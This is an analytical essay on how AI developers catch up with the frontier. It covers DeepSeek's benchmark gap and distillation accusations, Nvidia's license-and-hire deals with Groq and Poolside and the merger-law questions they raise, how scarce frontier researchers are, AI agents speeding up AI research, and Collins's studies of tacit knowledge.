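The bottom row comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI models. CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and models the chance of success as 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It finds the values that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

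V4 Pro did best on public tests. It scored 96 percent on a university mathematics contest, the same as GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating programs into another language, it scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78. CAISI has a stake in the result, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

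The same disagreement reappeared in the autumn. In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and a licence that lets anyone use it commercially. It scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a public ranking, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Bloomberg Intelligence concluded that China's best models were only 3 percent behind their US rivals, down from 15 percent early in the year, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). But on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which relies mostly on private material, an October update of V4.1 Flash scored 32, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

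A gap of 26 points equals six or seven months at the recent pace of nearly four points a month. This conversion is crude, but the result is close to CAISI's figure and to Epoch AI's average of seven months for Chinese models. DeepSeek also no longer leads among Chinese developers on this index, as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. DeepSeek's main attraction is its price. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that a million tokens of output cost $0.60 outside peak hours.

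DeepSeek came within a few months of the frontier by early 2025 and has since stayed about six months behind, or slightly more. Limited access to advanced chips is a plausible reason, since the largest gaps are on long, difficult tasks that laboratories train for with a lot of reinforcement learning. Public data on how much compute DeepSeek now uses are too sparse to confirm this.

### Learning without hiring

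A laboratory that can't recruit its rivals' staff can still read their papers, study their open models and train on their models' answers. DeepSeek has used published work heavily, like everyone else, and has published a lot of its own, including the designs that Moonshot and Microsoft reused.

R1 is a harder case, because OpenAI had not published the method behind o1 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. It had shown that longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning gave better results. Four months after the o1 preview, DeepSeek published a working method. The first version of R1, called R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples to imitate during that training. DeepSeek was well prepared, having described its own reinforcement learning technique in early 2024. The episode suggests that a capable team can sometimes rebuild a secret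 method once it knows that the method works.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, discards the answers that fail a check, and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. DeepSeek openly used answers from its own R1 model in this way to improve six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

Distillation can be cheap. A follower that collected 500,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, at $25 per million tokens, would pay $125,000, about what a researcher on one of the Meta pay packages reported by *Wired* would earn in fifteen hours. But the follower would not learn from the answers how to pretrain a large model or keep a cluster running, so it would still need a competent team and a good base model.

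On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks two months before the accusation. It also quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

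No public measurement settles how much DeepSeek's models learned from American ones. A gap between scores on familiar and private tests is a poor way to detect distillation. V4 Pro did better on familiar tests, as a model that had learned from another's answers might well do, but Muse Spark 1.3 and Grok 4.6 also fell sharply when Artificial Analysis switched to harder, more private tests. R1-Zero is some evidence that DeepSeek could make progress on its own, but it doesn't rule out help from American models elsewhere, since V3's training data came partly from a web that was already full of ChatGPT's answers.

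American developers learn from Chinese models too. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data from several open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling, even though its founders had held some of the most senior research jobs at OpenAI.

Governments may make this kind of learning harder. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) describe an American order that bars DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian purchasing. They think it is unclear whether the order also covers models that other companies have trained on DeepSeek's output, and they mention Nvidia's Nemotron models in this context. China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring developers to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, though approval would be automatic for open-source technology. If such rules closed off open models, companies trying to catch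 up would have a stronger reason to pay for people.

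## Nvidia's deals with Groq and Poolside, and what the law can stop

Nvidia makes the chips that most of these laboratories use to train their models, and has become the biggest spender on license-and-hire deals. Between September 2025 and August 2026 it made three, worth about $24 billion in total, or roughly four times what Microsoft and Google reportedly paid in the Inflection, Character.AI and Windsurf deals combined. The smallest, at about $900 million, was with Enfabrica, which designs hardware for connecting AI chips. The others were with Groq, a chip designer, and Poolside, which trained programming models.

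Nvidia has roughly 90 percent of the market for high-end data-centre processors, according to a letter to the company from US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026). The Groq deal therefore strengthened Nvidia in a market it already led. Its open Nemotron language models trail the best closed ones, and the Poolside deal was an attempt to catch up.

### Groq

Groq's chip, the language processing unit (LPU), runs trained models. It keeps a model's weights in fast memory on the chip, which reduces delays, as Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* explains. On 24 December 2025, Nvidia and Groq announced that Nvidia was taking a non-exclusive licence to this technology. Groq's founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, moved to Nvidia. Most of the staff reportedly went too, according to 杨's *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

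Press accounts usually give the price as $20 billion. Nvidia's annual report lists $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Nvidia (2026) reported in a quarterly filing that it still owed $986 million by late July. The $20 billion figure may include pay for the people who moved, but that is conjecture.

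Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, which is what a buyer pays beyond the assets it can list separately. Goodwill includes the value of a trained workforce, along with benefits such as extra sales. American accounting rules allow goodwill only when a company acquires a business, so Nvidia's accountants treated the deal as an acquisition, much as the CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team. Merger law uses a different test, so the accounting doesn't settle whether Nvidia should have notified the authorities.

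On 16 March 2026, less than three months after the deal, Nvidia announced a processor that used Groq's technology. Designing a new chip normally takes far longer, so Groq had probably done most of the work already. The licence may have saved Nvidia as much time as the new staff did.

Peddie reports in *Nvidia makes a dramatic, gigantic acquisition-licensing deal with Groq* that Groq still runs its cloud service, now under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards. In August 2026 investors valued the company at $3.5 billion, about half its value before the deal. Nvidia was one of those investors, so the valuation is weak evidence that Groq can still compete with Nvidia.

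### Poolside

Poolside agreed its deal with Nvidia on 21 August 2026. The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* (2026) takes the terms from a letter to Poolside's investors. Nvidia pays $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the Model Factory, the software Poolside used to build its Laguna models, and offers jobs to 109 employees. It also invests $1 billion in the remaining company, valued at $12 billion before the investment. Nvidia has yet to give its own account of the deal, because its report for the quarter to 25 October was overdue on 5 December, according to Dina's *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (2026).

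The three founders are staying, unlike those of Inflection, Character.AI and Groq. But the 109 offers probably cover most of the technical team. Poolside's chief executive, Eiso Kant, had said a month earlier that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers worked on its model. The fee is $55 million per offer, though Poolside plans to distribute it to its investors by the end of 2027. According to the letter, the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire".

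Poolside stopped building frontier models because it lost its chips. At the end of 2025 it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, and it missed the deadline. Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* concludes that the obstacle "had nothing to do with talent". Eight months later Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for the team's software.

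This is some of the better evidence that a lack of compute can stop a team that knows how to train models. But the founders had an obvious reason to blame a lack of chips when writing to their investors, and nobody can test their claim that 10,000 to 20,000 GB300s would have been enough for a model to rival the frontier. The number is plausible, since Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 chips of the previous version. The founders also wrote that the 2027 frontier will need a cluster more than ten times larger.

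Nvidia has the computing budget that Poolside lacked. As of July 2026, it had committed to spend $29 billion on cloud services for its own research, including Nemotron, and The Next Web reports that it is working towards a trillion-parameter open model. Nvidia told investors that open models increase demand for its chips, but it has not explained why Poolside's software is worth $6 billion. Poolside's group arrives with its code and much of its team intact, so the next large Nemotron models will be a good test of how much time that saves.

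### Why a licence may escape the filing

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the US government of large acquisitions before completing them. If a buyer is acquiring shares or assets worth more than a threshold, about $134 million in 2026, and no exemption applies, both companies must send forms and internal documents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. They must then wait 30 days before the buyer can take control.

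Most deals go ahead at that point. If an agency has concerns, it makes a "second request" for many more documents. The companies then can't close the deal until both have complied and, usually, another 30 days have passed. These reviews often take about a year in all. If the agency still objects, it has to ask a court to block the deal.

The law may not cover a license-and-hire deal, because the first check is whether the buyer has acquired shares or assets. Employees are neither, however much a buyer pays for them. A licence can count as an asset if it is exclusive, because the owner then gives up the right to use the technology or license it to others. With a non-exclusive licence the owner keeps those rights, so the buyer can argue that it has acquired nothing the law covers. This probably helps explain why Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia all chose non-exclusive licences, even when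 they hired most of the people who could develop the technology further.

Nvidia's $1 billion investment in Poolside falls under the law more easily, because it buys about 8 percent of the company. The Act exempts passive investors who hold no more than 10 percent. But Nvidia had already committed up to $1 billion to Poolside in October 2025, and an investor that also hires the technical team may not count as passive. Filings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia made one.

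Under 16 CFR 801.90, regulators must also disregard any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" notification, and judge the deal by its substance. Warren and Blumenthal cite this rule in arguing that Nvidia acquired Groq "in all but name".

The purpose is hard to prove. A buyer can say it wanted a licence to protect its new engineers from lawsuits, as Microsoft told the CMA. Saying it wanted to move quickly would be a riskier defence, because the waiting period is part of what makes an ordinary purchase slow.

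### The inquiry into the Groq deal

The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The investigation began soon after the deal was announced, and by September 2026 the department had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the Groq story showed the American system promoting innovation and rewarding entrepreneurs. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that this reply defends the deal's result without explaining its structure.

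Stanciuc reports that investigators could seek fines but are unlikely to make Nvidia unwind the deal. The maximum fine for failing to notify is a little over $53,000 a day. From the announcement to 5 December 2026, that would total about $18 million, or 0.1% of the deal's price. Nvidia made that much profit every 40 minutes in the quarter to July. Such a fine would not deter a company that expected the deal to save it even a few weeks.

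The government could also sue under ordinary antitrust law, which applies whether or not a company had to file, but it would have to show that the deal harmed competition. Stanciuc thinks this would be hard too, because the usual test in antitrust law is whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control.

In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the commission would also examine whether companies were using such deals to get around merger review. Senators Warren, Blumenthal and Ron Wyden wrote to both agencies about the practice in July 2024 and again in February 2026. Ferguson's statement does not delay any company, however, and Nvidia announced its Groq-based processor while the Justice Department was already investigating.

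### Restraints on the people who move

California, where many of these laboratories are based, does not enforce non-compete clauses against ordinary employees, so a researcher can leave OpenAI and start at Meta days later. The state makes an exception for people who sell a business and promise not to compete with the buyer. In a conventional acquisition, the buyer can therefore hold the founders to such a promise, which it couldn't do if it only hired them.

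British courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete clause, and employers can also make staff serve long notice periods away from work. In 2025 the press reported that Google DeepMind was holding some British researchers to restrictions of six months to a year. At the recent pace of progress, a researcher who spends a year away from work comes back knowing models about 14 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index.

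Trade-secret law applies everywhere, but it protects files and specific methods better than general skill. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that OpenAI had hired away staff to get xAI's secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the complaint because xAI had described the conduct of former employees without showing misconduct by OpenAI itself. The judge allowed xAI to amend the complaint. A laboratory that tells new hires to bring nothing from their old employer is therefore fairly safe.

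### China's veto over Manus

A government can also forbid a deal. At the end of December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, a maker of AI agents, for a reported $2 billion or more. Manus had started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. In January, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In April, the country's main planning agency prohibited the acquisition and ordered the companies to withdraw from it.

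Manus remained within China's reach after moving to Singapore. The case concerned agents built on other developers' models, so it probably did little to delay Meta's training of Muse. It matters more to founders and buyers elsewhere, who now have to consider where a team came from as well as where it is registered.

### Removing rivals or strengthening them

The Groq deal illustrates how these arrangements can harm competition. OpenAI had reportedly been considering Groq's chips for some of its work, but the talks ended after Nvidia's deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia. Other companies can still license Groq's technology, but Warren and Blumenthal argue that it will lose value now that the people who improved it work for Nvidia. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon wrote that the non-exclusive licence might "keep the fiction of competition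 alive" (quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement*, 2025). Employees can lose out too, as many at Windsurf did until Cognition bought the company.

Still, making it harder for people to move would protect the leading developers. A group of OpenAI's researchers founded Anthropic because they could leave together and start a competitor. If they had been bound by non-compete clauses, it might have begun a year later. The prospect of a license-and-hire deal also makes investors more willing to fund start-ups that might otherwise run out of money. Poolside had already stopped trying to build frontier models. If its engineers help Nvidia build strong open models, OpenAI and Anthropic will face more competition than they would have from Poolside alone.

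The better objection to the Groq deal is that Nvidia already dominated the market in which Groq competed. The same contract can increase competition if the buyer is trailing the market leader. Requiring companies to notify the authorities of all large license-and-hire deals would help the authorities distinguish harmful deals from harmless ones, but it would delay the harmless ones by a month. Lawmakers would also have to decide how many hires from one company amount to an acquisition. The British test, based on whether the team was a working business, is more flexible, but its results are harder for a buyer to predict.

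### How much delay each restraint adds

The estimates in the table are rough. They assume that the buyer already has chips and a place for the team to work.

| Restraint | Likely delay |
|---|---|
| US merger filing without a second request | 1 month |
| US merger filing with a second request | about a year |
| An inquiry after the deal, as with Groq | none so far |
| Non-compete clauses in California | none |
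| Notice periods and non-competes in Britain | up to a year for each person affected |
| A trade-secret suit | usually none for a team, perhaps months for someone who took files |
| A government veto | the buyer loses the deal and must start again |

Meta needed 10 to 15 months to get close to the frontier, so a year-long merger review could roughly double a follower's mobilization time, while a one-month delay would hardly matter. The buyer could also lose the team during a long review, since researchers with offers from other laboratories are unlikely to wait a year.

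But a follower that expected a long review could hire the same people one at a time. Meta completed most of its hiring spree in under three months and didn't need anyone's permission. Stricter merger rules alone would therefore probably delay a determined buyer by only a few months, unless rebuilding the code it could no longer license took longer.

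## How scarce frontier researchers are

A follower can hire people one at a time without a regulator's permission, but it is limited by how many suitable people there are. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, writes that relatively few people have the experience to train and improve frontier models, but gives no number. Press accounts from 2025 gave estimates from a few dozen to about a thousand. Those figures were guesses by people in the industry, and nobody seems to have published a count that others could reproduce.

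### Counting the people

Measured numbers vary even more, because each covers a different kind of work.

| Group | People | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's estimate for pretraining a model like Llama 3 | 2 or 3 | the minimum, given enough compute |
| xAI's founders in 2023 | 11 | everyone except Musk |
| Poolside's model team in July 2026 | fewer than 115 | engineers and researchers |
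| DeepSeek's V3 paper | 197 | all authors, including data labellers and business staff |
| OpenAI's o1 report | 265 | all listed authors |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | more than 3,000 | everyone Google credits |
| Ten AI companies in August 2026 | 20,900 | research and advanced engineering staff |

The bottom row comes from Zeki Data, a British company that compiled it from public information. It excludes managers, interns and customer-facing staff, and may miss other people. Most of the people it includes have probably never made a major decision about a large training run.

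At least 14 companies in the United States and China train large general-purpose models. If each has a core team of between 115 people (the figure for Poolside) and 265 (the figure for o1), then 1,600 to 3,700 people do this work. If ten people on each team make the main decisions, there are 140 such people. The press estimates may therefore differ mostly because they cover different groups of people.

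These numbers don't measure how many people could do the work if they had the chance. If six laboratories each start two large pretraining runs a year, and ten people lead each run, at most 120 people can gain that experience in a year, even if thousands more would be good at it. Experienced people are scarce partly because the chips needed for practice are expensive.

### Movement between laboratories

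Zeki also compared how many researchers and engineers each laboratory hired with how many it lost.

| Laboratory | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in these staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152 percent |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97 percent |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not reported |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27 percent |

Anthropic's ratio of hires to departures partly reflects its growth. A laboratory that grows by a share *g* in a year and loses a share *d* of its starting staff makes 1 + *g*/*d* hires per departure. By this formula, the table implies that Anthropic loses about 7 percent of its staff a year and OpenAI about 21 percent. At the same loss rate, Anthropic would have made fewer than five hires per departure if it had grown only as fast as DeepMind. These figures are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years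 and the ratios cover only 2025.

An older survey by the venture capital firm SignalFire ranked the laboratories similarly. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the people it hired in the previous two years, DeepMind 78 percent and OpenAI 67 percent. DeepMind's position has since weakened. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about 12 people for each one who left, six times the recent ratio. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

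Those moves don't increase the total number of experienced people. But the four laboratories in the table can't have grown mainly by hiring from one another. Each made at least two hires per departure, so even if everyone who left one of them joined another, at least half of their recruits must have come from somewhere else, such as universities, other technology companies or smaller laboratories.

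DeepMind gained more specialists in language and multimodal models than it lost, although Nolan reports a net loss. Nolan bases this on their share of leavers (19.2 percent) and joiners (15.6 percent). But DeepMind hired about two people for each one who left, so for every 100 departures it lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31. It may still have lost experience, because a headcount gives a new graduate the same weight as a senior researcher such as Noam Shazeer.

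### How long it takes to train someone

Universities already produce many graduates in machine learning, physics and mathematics, so a laboratory doesn't have to wait the five years or so that a doctorate usually takes. Most of these graduates lack experience of building a large model from design to release. Meta took nine months to rebuild its pretraining stack and release Muse Spark, and Microsoft and Amazon each needed about a year once they backed one team fully. A capable graduate on such a team could therefore work on one full generation of models in a year. DeepSeek's largely home-trained staff produced R1 within 18 months of the company's founding.

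A hiring spree is faster than training researchers, taking about three months in Meta's case, so a developer in a hurry to catch up would rather pay for experienced researchers than train its own. A spree can still indirectly enlarge the pool of experienced researchers if the laboratory that loses people trains replacements.

Secrecy delays outsiders who learn from published research. The *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo in 2025 on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules may also have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists, so some of the people whose ideas the policy was meant to protect may have left because of it.

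### What high pay proves

Google's payment for Shazeer and Meta's offers made more sense because those companies spend so much on computing. If a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on compute and one researcher makes that compute 1 percent more productive, the gain is worth $100 million a year. The same researcher making the same improvement at a laboratory that spends $100 million a year would produce a gain worth $1 million a year.

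A budget of that size is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At $2 per chip per hour, the rental price used in the well-known estimate of DeepSeek V3's cost, a million H100s would cost $17.5 billion a year. Many of Anthropic's chips serve customers, so its research budget is smaller than the cost of all its chips.

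Competition determines how much of the gain from a hire goes to the researcher. If one laboratory would gain $100 million from a hire and no other would gain more than $10 million, an offer slightly above $10 million should be enough. If another company with a $10 billion budget starts bidding, the price can rise towards $100 million. Meta's hiring spree could therefore have raised pay several times over in 2025 even if the number of capable researchers stayed the same.

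High pay shows that supply can't grow quickly. Companies would not offer tens of millions of dollars if they could train an equally good researcher in a few months. High pay also shows that employers think they can identify the best people, but they may be wrong. According to OODA Loop, Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented employees whom Meta had not approached. If he was right, the offers partly reflected whose names Meta knew. He also had a financial reason to refuse, since matching the offers would have been expensive.

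### AI systems as extra researchers

AI laboratories can now add research labour without hiring anyone. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervised. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they involve and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

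OpenAI measures how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. In October, agents finished 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, so better models may not account for all of the gain.

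Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). They seem especially good at problems that used to require a colleague's help. Several OpenAI teams had held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

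OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its compute, so they seem to value each percent of compute slightly more than each percent of headcount. The question was hypothetical, but the answers don't suggest that a shortage of people is the tightest limit at OpenAI.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

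Laboratories pay top researchers in large part to decide what to try, which is a different skill from finishing assigned tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this decision-making on eight research problems, including selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. A model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the study compared models with the best human attempt on each problem.

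Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that best attempt. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was clearly more efficient, but by an uncertain amount. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chips, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months.

Unlike most frontier research, each problem came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of Opus 5.0, an older model, fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. Models were also worse than the best humans at judging whether an improvement was real or due to chance. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

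None of 540 of the models' final submissions contained a truly new component. Most combined or tuned published methods. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no inventions in about 1,600 experiments they checked from the most efficient tenth of runs, including failed and rejected ones. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, even structural changes to a published method were rare, appearing in at most one in 30 of each model's submissions.

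But the human experts didn't invent anything new either. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that AI can replace skilled experimental work, and weak evidence about how well AI or the experts can invent.

Models may already be contributing ideas at OpenAI. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, staff credited people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. For now, agents probably reduce the need for people who debug, monitor and tune. They probably also make people with good new ideas more valuable, because a laboratory can test more ideas. Laboratories also want people who can automate research itself. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left in the summer of 2026 and, Axios reported, was returning to OpenAI to work on automating research.

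### How much faster the work goes

METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, though different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. AI assistance alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

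Adding research labour speeds up progress less than proportionally, because experiments also need chips. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If the same relationship holds for smaller gains, doubling everyone's speed would make progress about 35 percent faster.

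Anthropic may have been roughly at that point in the spring. Its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026), in a METR note, infers from this that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's effective output. METR's larger estimate for the autumn could mean that the agents had improved, or that labour matters more than the Redwood post assumes.

### Followers can buy help, but leaders get it first

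A follower can rent much of this labour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. At that rate, a team of 100 would spend $60 million over 250 working days, less than one year of the largest pay package *Wired* reported at Meta. Heavy users would raise the bill, since the top tenth at OpenAI used at least $23,000 a day.

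A laboratory with less skilled researchers could catch up by buying access to an AI model that plans experiments well. Suppose the leading laboratory's researchers are as good as TasteVal's experts, while a follower's researchers need twice as much compute for the same result. If both laboratories let Opus 5.5 plan their experiments, both become 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, and the follower is no longer at a disadvantage in this kind of work.

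But the developer of a frontier model can use it internally before selling it, which The Rundown AI considers a substantial advantage. At the recent pace of improvement on TasteVal, a leader whose private model is three months ahead would again be twice as efficient as the follower, while a one-month lead would make it about 26 percent more efficient. These figures assume that results from small, tidy problems carry over to frontier research, which they may not.

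Laboratories may also differ in how well they use the same models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence before publication, and explains in the assessment that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks competitors could still learn something useful from how it works.

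AI agents should help most where a company has plenty of chips but too few experienced people, as Amazon and Microsoft did in 2024. They are less help to a lab that is trying to catch up but is short of chips, because rivals with more chips can use the same agents to run more experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI.

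## What knowledge moves with people and what stays behind

A follower that hires an experienced researcher is paying partly for what that person learned at the old laboratory. Some of that knowledge moves with the researcher, and the rest stays in the laboratory's software, data and working habits. The main studies of people who change employers cover financial analysts, surgeons, inventors and start-up staff, not people who train AI models. They are useful here because they measure how much a person's performance depends on the workplace and whether moving with colleagues helps.

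### What experienced model builders know

Suppose a laboratory has 2 trillion tokens of good code and wants code to make up 30 percent of a 15-trillion-token training run. It needs 4.5 trillion tokens of code, so the model would train on each piece more than twice on average. Repetition helps less each time, so someone has to decide whether to accept the repetition, add worse code or settle for a smaller share. A published recipe may give the 30 percent figure without the reasons for it, and the same figure could be wrong for a team with different code.

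During a training run, engineers watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. A sudden jump often corrects itself, while a slow drift can come from a fault that will ruin the model. On 10,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each, training costs $480,000 a day. An engineer who recognizes a fault after one day instead of five saves about $1.9 million, though repeatedly stopping healthy runs also wastes money. Written rules help with familiar faults, but engineers recognize new ones from having seen many runs go wrong, and they can't always explain what made them suspicious.

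Researchers also remember ideas that didn't work, which laboratories seldom publish. Suppose 20 changes to a model look equally promising but only one helps. A team that tests them in random order needs 10.5 tests on average to find it. If a recruit knows that 15 of them failed elsewhere, the team can skip those and needs only three tests on average. Such knowledge is secret rather than tacit, since the recruit could pass it on in one conversation. But a confidentiality agreement may forbid that conversation, and the knowledge may also mislead, because an idea that failed at one laboratory may work with another's data.

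Deciding when to trust a small experiment is probably harder. Suppose method A has an error of C^(−0.05) and method B has an error of 1.1 × C^(−0.07), where C is compute as a multiple of the amount used in the smallest test. B's error is 10 percent higher in the smallest test and 5 percent higher with ten times the compute. The methods are equal at about 117 times, and at 10,000 times B's error is 8.5 percent lower. A team that runs only the smallest test will reject the better method. If it also runs the test with ten times the compute, it must judge whether the change from 10 to 5 percent is a trend or noise, and larger tests cost more.

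When a researcher leaves, the knowledge behind these decisions splits roughly as follows.

| Task | The researcher takes | The old laboratory keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | a sense of which sources help | the cleaned data and the results for each mixture |
| Spotting a failing run | memories of earlier failures | monitoring software and logs |
| Avoiding bad ideas | the main failures | the full record of experiments |
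| Trusting a small test | judgment about which trends continue | measurements for its own family of models |

Working relationships carry over to a new employer only if the colleagues move together. An engineer who sees a strange loss curve may know that one colleague wrote the software that feeds data to the model and that another had a similar problem in the spring. Asking both of them might solve the problem in an hour. An engineer who moves alone still knows what to ask, but has to find out who at the new company can answer. If all three move together, they can still consult one another, although they will have to learn or write new software.

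### Knowledge that papers left out

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists copied the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in early 1970, two years after first getting it to work. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to by the summer of 1971. Collins interviewed members of all seven and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them.

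In Harry Collins's study of laser laboratories, nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several had tried. The successful laboratories learned through visits, phone calls and people who moved. Only four of the 12 links through which the knowledge reached them involved a long-term move, so a laboratory could often learn enough without hiring anyone.

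In an interview with Physics Today, Collins gave an example of what the documents left out. A circuit diagram shows that a large capacitor connects to the laser's top electrode, but not where to put it. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Those with only the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work.

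Experience also taught people what they could ignore. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it could not do. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

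Some of the gaps were deliberate. Scientists let competitors visit and answered their questions, but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed details they didn't know to ask about. A member of the Canadian laboratory said a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". AI developers' technical reports may have similar gaps, and readers can't easily tell whether the developer withheld a missing detail or nobody thought to write it down.

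A lack of tacit knowledge can hold back other labs for years. Researchers in Moscow measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, and Western scientists could not repeat the result for about twenty years. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes this partly to missing tacit knowledge. Part of the skill was supporting the crystal without absorbing its energy.

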